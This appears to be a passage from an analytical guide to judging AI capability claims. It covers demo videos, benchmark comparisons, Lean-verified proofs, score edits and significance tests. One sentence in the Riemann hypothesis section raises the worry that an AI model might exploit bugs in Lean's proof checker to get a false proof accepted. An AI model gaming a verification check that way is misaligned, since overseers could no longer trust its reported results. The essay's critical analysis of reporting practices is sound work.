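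One demonstration involved rock-paper-scissors. Given only a picture of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It interpreted two extended fingers as the number two. It recognized the game only when a single prompt showed all three hand positions and included the words "Hint: it's a game."

The hint made the task much easier by revealing that the gestures belonged to a game. The model then only had to think of a game that uses a fist, a flat hand and two fingers, and rock, paper, scissors is the obvious answer. A person had also picked out the three moments that mattered, which a model watching live video would have to do itself. Chen gave no result for the three pictures without the hint, so it is unclear whether Gemini needed it.

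The cup game was easier than it looked for a similar reason. Three cups allow only three possible swaps. Google showed the model two of them in worked examples, including how to write down the ball's new position, and then asked about the third. A model could be right a third of the time by guessing the swap at random, or every time by naming the pair it had not yet seen. Gemini may well have read the pictures correctly, but one success can't show that it did. Chen acknowledged that Gemini sometimes got the game wrong and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it, but did not say how often it failed.

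### The disclaimer and Google's defence

Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023) quotes the notice in the demo video's YouTube description: "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity." Viewers who read this could tell that the real model was slower and wordier, but not that it had received typed text and still pictures.

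Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, responded the next day by pointing to the developer blog and posting a second video, in which Gemini received a still image with typed text and took four to five seconds to answer. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the original video showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini". A few days later, Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of its chatbot Bard, said that the video was "completely real" and that all the prompts and responses were too (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

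This defence is partly right. Nobody has shown that Google invented an answer, and the company published its method on its own initiative. But the video mainly gave the impression of a live conversation, which never took place. Google also told the BBC that the voiceover came directly from the written prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the map scene. In that scene, the speaker asks the model to come up with a game, but the prompt in Chen's post already contains the rules.

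A forecaster who took the video at face value would have concluded that Gemini could hold live conversations about video by December 2023. Google did later release live voice and video to Gemini's users, so the forecaster would have been wrong only about the timing.

### Gemini Ultra's score on MMLU

A headline result from the same launch had a similar problem. Google's product page compared scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It showed 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, the largest of the new models, beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google stated in a small note that the evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

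Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes how both models were tested. GPT-4's 86.4% was a "5-shot" score, meaning the prompt contained five sample questions with their answers before the real question. For the 90.0% score, Gemini Ultra worked through each question 32 times. If enough of the attempts agreed, the software took the majority answer. Otherwise, it discarded them all and used the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability without any written reasoning.

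Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 25 of the 32 attempts choose B, the software submits B. If the most popular answer gets only 12 votes, the software submits the model's immediate answer instead. The idea is that written reasoning may do more harm than good on questions where the model's attempts often disagree. Google set the actual threshold separately for each model, using questions reserved for that purpose.

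The report includes scores for both models with both methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 points |
| 32 attempts with a fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 points |

Google's page compared Gemini's score using an elaborate method with GPT-4's score using a simpler one, for a lead of 3.6 points. When both models used the simpler method, Gemini was behind. The newsletter thezvi noticed this at the time. The elaborate method added 6.3 points to Gemini's score but only 0.9 to GPT-4's. Google was fair to run GPT-4 with the elaborate method too, but it had also invented that method.

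The claim that Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert level also depends on this method. The benchmark's creators put that level at 89.8%. Gemini scored about a quarter of a point above it with 32 attempts and six points below it with one.

Customers also could not use Gemini Ultra yet. Robison noted that it would not be released until the following year and that Bard ran on the smaller Gemini Pro. Pro scored 71.8% on MMLU (5-shot), close to the 70% scored by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. People who tried Bard that week after reading about Ultra's 90% score were using a much weaker system.

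### What a demonstration leaves out

Readers could at least reconstruct a fair comparison on MMLU from Google's report, but they can rarely do so from a video, because it omits most of what a test would record.

The biggest omission in a demonstration video is usually the failure rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time can produce the same footage as one that succeeds 95% of the time, but it may be useless to a customer.

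The number of takes matters because a developer can keep recording until something works. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of five, the chance of at least one good take in ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Selecting successful takes has a larger effect when a video is edited together from separate scenes. Suppose that a video has eight scenes and the model gets each one right half the time. It would complete all eight in one unbroken session only about once in 256 tries. A team that films each scene until it works will need about 16 takes in total, and the finished video will show none of the failures.

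If a developer states the number of attempts, even a small number is informative. Ten successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of at least 74%, because a less reliable model would succeed ten times in a row less than 5% of the time. This holds only if the developer decided beforehand to make ten attempts and reported all of them.

Cutting the delay from a demonstration video hides how much computing the model needed and whether people could use it as shown. A wait of four or five seconds is no problem for someone sorting photographs, but it makes a spoken conversation awkward. In a demonstration of programming or research, a cut may hide hours of work and a high cost.

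When a demonstration video leaves out the prompts, viewers can't see any hints, worked examples or instructions the model was given. They then credit the model with steps a person had already taken, as in the map game.

Human help can also continue during the task. In a coin trick described by Chen, a person chose the stills and asked Gemini a series of questions. Gemini first reported that the coin was gone, then summarized the sequence when asked to. Gemini did not suggest that the coin had been palmed until the person asked how the coin had disappeared. The model produced each answer itself, but it might have stopped at the first one without the person's follow-up questions.

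A live demonstration rules out editing and makes failures visible, but the developer still chooses the task and can rehearse it many times. Android Authority's advice to take only demonstrations before a live audience at face value therefore goes a little too far. The better safeguard is for outsiders to try the task themselves with small changes, such as a different order of swaps in the cup game. They need the prompts and access to the same model to do this. Google supplied prompts at once and promised access soon.

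### The ten Erdős problems

Announced discoveries are often easier to check than videos because outsiders can examine the result. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by Paul Erdős. He also claimed that it had made progress on eleven more and that all of the problems had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

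Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website cataloguing these problems, replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found existing publications, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. It began with a modest post about using the model to search the literature. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". That was accurate, since Bloom's site lists a problem as open when Bloom knows of no solution. Weil turned "listed as open" into "previously unsolved", and a useful literature search became a breakthrough in mathematics.

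A computer check of the proofs would not have caught this mistake, because the solutions could all be correct even if someone else had found them first. To judge an announced discovery, a reader needs to know both whether the result is right and whether it is new. Someone who knows the field thoroughly has to determine whether it is new, and here such a person did so within days.

OpenAI's false claim about ten problems is evidence about the company's communication, but it is weak evidence of how soon a model would solve such problems. Some commentators became too pessimistic after the episode. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took it as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was looking "ever fuzzier". Within a year, GPT-6 Astra had solved two Erdős problems that really were open, in Epoch AI's test. A forecaster who discards a bad claim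 should return to their earlier estimate, not a lower one.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI made a much larger claim and gave much better evidence. It published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that paper's construction.

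*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also repaired 14 others by October 10, and describes this as normal for advanced mathematics. Together the withdrawals and repairs affected about 2% of the manuscripts. The share with errors is at least that high, since specialists could not have read 722 papers in four days.

Readers had reason to trust some papers more than others. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that around 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable code in Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers did. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

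The presence of Lean code does not settle the matter by itself. The Xena post sets out four questions to ask about it:

1. Does the theorem stated in the code match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Do reliable checking programs accept the proof?

The first question is often the hardest for outsiders to answer. The post gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version doesn't exclude zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

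A more practical problem is that the code may prove only part of what the paper announces. For about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed it did.

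### The Riemann hypothesis

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, passed all four tests within about a day. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong. Going by that record alone, a forecaster should have given a new announcement almost no weight.

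This proof came from Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who had worked with the company's AI, Claude. On November 20, Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. Reading the code at 1,000 lines a day would take about 46 years, but nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true.

Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. A small program called the kernel goes through the finished proof and accepts each step only if it follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. It works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People have to examine only the statement of the theorem, which takes two lines for the Riemann hypothesis. That statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, and experts had vetted it there before Alpöge's release.

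On November 21 the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.

Several independently written checkers also accepted the Riemann proof. The community wanted more than one because, during 2026, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to get a false proof accepted, although Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. One of the checkers, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

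The check also took little time and computing power. Sutherland kept a public log of the tests in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and most of them finished on the day of the release. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a machine running 64 parallel threads. Sutherland posted the files and instructions so that anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory could repeat the check. Sutherland's use of Anthropic's Claude Code to run the tests matters little here, though it might look like a conflict of interest, because other people can run the same checkers on the same files without any AI.

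The log also contains two results that could be mistaken for rejections. Older versions of two checkers did not process the proof because they did not support one of its features. The current version of con-leche accepted it.

Some checks are harder. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. The author did not comment on the proof until the code had compiled.

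A claim that anyone can easily check deserves nearly full weight once several outsiders have checked it, even if it is astonishing and comes from a company with a product to sell. So a forecaster did not have to wait months for journals to review the Riemann proof. The OpenAI papers without Lean code deserve less weight at first and more as specialists work through them.

### What a checked proof does not show

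A proof can be certain while the model's ability remains unclear. The Lean community certified a theorem, but the certificate does not show how many other problems Claude had failed to solve, how much Alpöge contributed or how much the work cost. A demonstration video leaves out the same kind of information. If a company tries 100 famous problems and solves one, the announcement may look the same as if it had tried only one.

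OpenAI was more open about failures. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so results on 372 of them represent a rate of 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. If only full solutions count, the model solved about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000.

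Leech and colleagues call the result "insanely impressive" but point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. Such rates depend heavily on which problems are counted. A model that solves 6% of the hardest open problems may be stronger than one that solves 45% of an easier collection, so the drop does not mean the model got worse.

The human contribution seems to have been small in most cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. However, OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot check whether the other prompts contained hints.

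OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive kind of reasoning for customers. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success is about 11 times higher (4,000/372), or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is still cheap for a result that mathematicians had sought for years, but a forecaster estimating what a research budget could buy should use the cost per success.

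Checking that a proof is correct does not settle who deserves credit for it either. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints that earlier OpenAI papers fell short of academic standards. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates. Such disputes affect how much credit for an advance goes to the model and how much to earlier work by people.

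To estimate how often a model succeeds, a forecaster needs a list of problems chosen before the model tried them and a count of every failure. Epoch AI's Erdős test, on which Astra scored 3%, meets both conditions.

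## Deciding whether two scores really differ

Some gaps between a launch score and an outside test are far too large to be chance, such as the 15-point gap for o3 on FrontierMath. When the gap is only a point or two, the reader first has to decide whether the scores really differ. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, Epoch AI compared reported scores for eight developers' models with its own results and found no significant difference for any of them.

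### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

For each developer, Epoch AI chose the model that had performed best in its own tests. It collected the reported scores from launch posts, papers and documentation, and ran a z-test for each model, dividing the difference between the reported score and its own by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5, that is (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2 = 0.55. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have been significant.

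| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
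| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed. The other seven scores come from the developers.

Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also saw no sign that developers had raised their scores by taking a majority vote among many answers. No reported score in the table is more than 2.8 points above Epoch AI's, which rules out large exaggerations for these models but is much weaker evidence against small ones. With the table's typical standard error of 2.7 points, a reported score had to differ from Epoch AI's by 5.3 points to count as significant. This test would have missed a three-point inflation about four times in five.

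### A small tilt in the developers' favour

Six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to land above or below Epoch AI's, six or more of the seven would land above it about once in 16 times, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence that developers' scores tend to be higher.

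A test that also uses the size of the differences gives a clearer result. The seven differences have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so the standard error of their average is 1.0/√7, or about 0.4 points. The average is three times that. With only seven values, chance would produce an average this far from zero about 2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the test was chosen after seeing the table.

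The error bars may also be too wide for this purpose. If they were the right size, about a third of the values in the z column should be above 1 or below −1. None of the eight is, which would happen only about 5% of the time.

### What Epoch AI's error bars cover

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two sources of chance in a score, the choice of questions and the variation between runs. If a model answers n questions K times each, the variance of its average score is

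(V + A/K)/n

V measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and A measures how much its score varies when it answers the same question again. Running each question more times reduces only the part of the variance that comes from A. Miller shows that when difficulty is spread evenly, six runs per question remove five-ninths of the variance, and even an unlimited number would remove only two-thirds.

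Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and computes its errors with a method from a 2024 paper, evidently Miller's. The result for GPT-5 can be taken apart as follows:

1. For a single run, V + A = 0.845 × 0.155 = 0.131.
2. Epoch AI's standard error of 2.2 points implies that V + A/16 = 198 × 0.022² = 0.096.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives A = 0.037 and V = 0.094.

The choice of questions therefore contributes √(0.094/198), or 2.2 points, which is nearly all of the error bar. Variation between runs contributes 1.4 points for a single run and 0.3 points for an average of 16 runs.

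OpenAI and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions. If the questions happened to suit GPT-5, they raised both scores equally and did not affect the difference, so only the variation between runs matters when judging whether the two scores agree. An error bar that covers the choice of questions is useful for estimating how well GPT-5 would do on other questions like these.

That amount depends on how many times OpenAI ran the test. Neither a single run nor a single majority vote could have produced 85.7%, because each gives a whole number of right answers, and 169 out of 198 is 85.4% while 170 is 85.9%. OpenAI therefore probably averaged several runs. With four runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so GPT-5's gap of 1.2 points is not significant. With 16, the standard error is about 0.5 points and the gap is significant.

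The same calculation for Llama 4 Maverick gives a standard error of about 1.0 point if Meta did four runs and 0.7 if it did 16. The 2.8-point gap would be significant in either case. These estimates assume that Epoch AI ran both models 16 times. It may have run some other models only once, since the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the size expected from a single run.

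A real difference of one or two points could come from the tester's methods as easily as from the developers', so it would not show that developers cheat. Developers may use a prompt that suits their model, while Epoch AI gives every model the same instructions and leaves other settings at their defaults. Epoch AI also gives no marks for a correct answer in the wrong format.

More recent results don't show the same tilt. OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, while Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 96.1% at maximum effort and 96.3% at the next setting down. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported 94.6% and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists 95.2%. Even if the tilt is real, 1.1 points on this test is about two questions, too few to affect most decisions.

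### What a question-by-question comparison would add

Total scores don't show how often two runs disagree on individual questions. Suppose a developer reports 170 right answers out of 198 and a tester finds 162, a gap of 4 percentage points. If these scores came from two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 3.7 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

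Suppose the marks for each question are available, and the two runs disagree on only ten questions, with the developer's run right on nine and the tester's on one. If both setups were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either run, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. If the runs had instead disagreed on 40 questions, split 24 to 16, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

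This is called a *paired* comparison. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated its benefit on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For two typical models that solve about half the problems, an ordinary comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. In most of the more than 100,000 model pairs Wang examined across many tests, the variation between runs was larger than the remaining variation from the choice of questions, so repeated runs were well worth the extra computation.

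Marks for each question would also help to explain a gap. If the tester's extra failures were all empty answers, the cause would probably be a faulty connection, but if they were all refusals or all in chemistry, that would suggest other causes. Epoch AI already publishes logs of its GPQA runs, including every answer, so a developer would only need to publish its own marks for the same questions. Miller recommends that technical reports include the paired difference between models and its standard error, so that readers don't have to calculate them.

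### How far the GPQA result extends

Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison covers one benchmark and one model per developer. GPQA Diamond is also easy to reproduce. The model picks one of four answers to each question, with no tools or long tasks, so a special harness can improve little. Agreement on GPQA Diamond doesn't guarantee agreement on tests with many steps, such as SWE-bench Verified, where the harness matters most according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

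Taking only the best model from each developer also left out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a 10-point gap on GPQA, in favor of the later Claude Opus 4.1. With Epoch AI's standard error of 3 points, the same z-test gives 10/3 = 3.3 for the Sonnet gap, which is highly significant.

Agreement between the developer's score and the tester's does not rule out contamination. GPQA's questions have been public for years, and a model that had memorized some of them would score too high in both runs.

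### The edits to the GPT-6 Astra announcement

The scores a developer publishes can also change within hours. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it and republished it later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed. OpenAI said it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the post but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

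Some of the numbers changed more than once. The last column shows OpenAI's post as it stood on September 5:

| Score | First copy | Later that day | September 4 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
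| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

The largest change in the mathematics scores, a drop of almost ten points for a competitor's model, Fable 5.1, amounts to four problems. Epoch AI bases scores for the current Tier 4 on its 41 private problems, and the percentages are consistent with that total. Fable 5.1's scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 34 and 33.

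The standard error of a score of 36 out of 41 is √(0.878 × 0.122/41), or 5.1 percentage points, and it is larger for the lower scores. But this again includes variation from the choice of questions, and the questions did not change that afternoon. The two GPT-5 Pro runs on the old Tier 4 are a better guide. They disagreed on four problems, so the difference between two such runs has a standard error of √4 = 2 problems.

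If Fable 5.1 is about as variable, a change of two problems is ordinary. A change of four would occur about 5% of the time, so it could be chance, but a change in settings is at least as plausible. The score also may not come from a new run, since Forlini notes that scores for competitors' models usually come from published leaderboards. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives 88% for the earlier Claude Fable 5 in Epoch AI's own test, which matches the 87.8% that OpenAI listed.

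The change in the hallucination rate is harder to judge because OpenAI has not published the number of test items. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 2.0 points, and chance could easily explain a drop to 2%. With 1,000 items, the standard error would be 0.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Sol's rate fell by a similar amount in the same edit and returned to its old value along with Astra's. Chance would rarely move both rates together like this, so OpenAI probably switched both models to a different version of the test or different settings, then switched back.

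One more edit looks like a choice between existing results. OpenAI's pre-launch draft for journalists listed 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post listed 99.9%. ARC Prize obtained both scores with OpenAI's memory features, the first at maximum reasoning effort and the second at high. According to a note in the post, scores are "the maximum at any effort". The higher number follows that rule, but reporting the highest of several scores creates a selection effect.

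### What OpenAI and its critics said about the edits

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. The company said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the available model's performance.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They said this can be done quickly and makes for better marketing. They also criticized OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for giving "barely any details" about the hallucination test. Its short section on hallucinations describes ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, but does not give the number of conversations.

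Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. He said that the model version, its computing limits, the harness and the grading are typically all still changing in the days before a launch, and that each can alter a score.

The edits don't show a consistent attempt to favour Astra. Two Claude models gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. Sol's score on recent software flaws also rose, so Astra's score was about three times Sol's instead of seven. Most of the changes that helped Astra were gone within two days. This looks more like a disorderly launch than a plan, although some selective rerunning is still possible. OpenAI's explanation, noise of "a few percentage points", is plausible for shifts of that size. It is less satisfying for a hallucination rate that halved and then doubled, because that much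 noise is as large as the rate itself.

Chen proposed that companies state what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI does something close to this in the Astra system card, which has a dated change log. In an entry for September 22, OpenAI says it corrected Astra's HealthBench results because of a misconfiguration. It doesn't specify the misconfiguration, but a reader can tell that the setup was at fault and that the model had not changed. The launch post had no such log, so journalists had to reconstruct its edits from web archives.

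### Why table scores hold up better than headline results

Outsiders reproduced the GPQA Diamond score in the Astra announcement almost exactly, but the ARC-AGI-3 score was 37 points lower in a different harness. The announcement gave the ARC-AGI-3 score in its opening paragraph and the GPQA Diamond score in a table far down the page. Maverick's launch followed the same pattern, with a GPQA score that roughly held up and an Arena score that did not.

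Part of the reason is that the tests in the tables are often old and standardized. Many organisations run them with well-known settings, so a developer can expect someone to check the number within days. On GPQA, the best models also score so close to 100% that there is little room for a large gap. Headline results more often come from new or very hard tests, where extra computing, a special harness or an unreleased version can raise the score a lot.

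Choosing which result to headline can also exaggerate a model's performance, even when every test is fair. Suppose a developer runs 30 tests, each with a standard error of 3 points, and headlines the result that most exceeds expectations. If the results differed from expectations only by luck, the headline score would be about two standard errors, or 6 points, too high. Repeating that test with new questions would remove those 6 points on average, while repeating the other 29 would barely change their average score. An outsider who checked only the headline result would therefore conclude that the developer exaggerated, even though someone who checked a random row of the table would find it accurate.

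When independent tests confirm a developer's ordinary scores, that is good evidence that the developer runs standard tests competently and reports them honestly. It is only weak support for the headline result, which needs its own check.

### How to compare two scores

The first thing to check is the number of questions, which may be in a footnote, on the benchmark's page or in the paper that introduced the test. If the number is missing, readers can sometimes work it out from the percentages, as they can for Tier 4, which has 41 problems.

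Next, compute the standard error. The table shows it for a score of 80% on five well-known tests, with the gap that two scores need to be significant:

| Test | Questions | Standard error | Gap needed, different questions | Gap needed, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 41 | 6.2 points | 17 points | 12 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 4.9 points | 14 points | 10 points |
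| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.8 points | 8 points | 6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.8 points | 5 points | 4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.8 points | 2 points | 1.6 points |

The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb that when two models each answer the same questions once, the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. Two runs of one model should differ somewhat less, and averages over many runs even less. By any of these measures, the edit that raised Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 57.7% to 57.9% was meaningless, since 0.2 points is about an eighth of one task.

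The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which isn't always true. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several answers wrong. Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, warns that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

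The next step is to match the settings: the model version, the set of questions, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the harness. A newer setting to match is how the test handles questions blocked by a safety filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, explains that testers of Claude Fable 5 had to either count blocked questions as failures or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer them. If a filter blocks 10 of 200 questions and the older model would get eight of them right, the score differs by 4 points between the two methods. Artificial Analysis (2026) allowed substitute models when it tested Fable 5.1, and they produced about 4% of the output.

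If the gap is larger than chance would explain and the settings match, it is fair to call it a discrepancy and ask the developer to explain it. If the settings differ, that alone may explain the gap. A gap too small to be significant doesn't prove that the scores agree. Sol's two scores on recent software flaws, 5.5% and 11.5%, come from a test with only 20 flaws, so the 6-point gap could easily be chance. But OpenAI's footnote attributes the lower score to a run that stopped after 300 steps, a limit that customers using maximum effort would not have. OpenAI had told Forlini instead that the higher score reflected a level of reasoning customers could not buy. A significance calculation can't show which score describes the product, so the reader still has to find out what customers get.

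## Asking what a confirmed score says about real work

A company's description of a score can be wrong even if outsiders can reproduce the score exactly. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that law graduates in the United States take to become lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The score was 298 out of 400. Later work supported the claim that GPT-4 passed, but not the claim that it scored around the top 10%.

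### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam has a multiple-choice half and an essay half, each worth 200 points. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 on the essays. Turning the total into a percentile requires knowing how people scored, which the exam's administrators do not publish. OpenAI gave no source for its percentile figure.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the likely source to a chart from the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are easier to beat. The middle score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups as well:

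| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers (Illinois) | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average for first-time test takers from official data and inferred the spread of total scores from New York's pass rate. On that curve, 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. So 69 of every 100 first-timers pass, and GPT-4 beat 31 of those 69 (62 − 31), or 45%. The paper's abstract gives 48%, but the calculation supports 45%.

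The claim that GPT-4 passed held up. Its score was well above 270, and Tech Brew (2024) reports that it was enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half 50 times, and GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original test. GPT-4 did far better than the previous model, GPT-3.5, whichever comparison group is used, since GPT-3.5 scored around the 2nd percentile of first-timers.

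The essay score is less certain. The researchers who ran the original test were not trained bar examiners and reported no official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown. The essays were the weaker half of GPT-4's result, so a marking error there could matter. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile.

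Even an accurate percentile would not have shown how well GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and answering multiple-choice questions is not part of a lawyer's daily work. A reader who took the announcement to mean that GPT-4 was better than 90% of lawyers was mistaken even if the score was right, because the percentile compared GPT-4 with test takers on exam questions.

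### Hallucination rates of 4.2% and 59%

Two different measurements can also share a name. OpenAI's launch post gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, a number OpenAI changed and then restored within a day. On the day OpenAI published the 4.2% figure, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the same model's rate at 51%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave the newer GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%.

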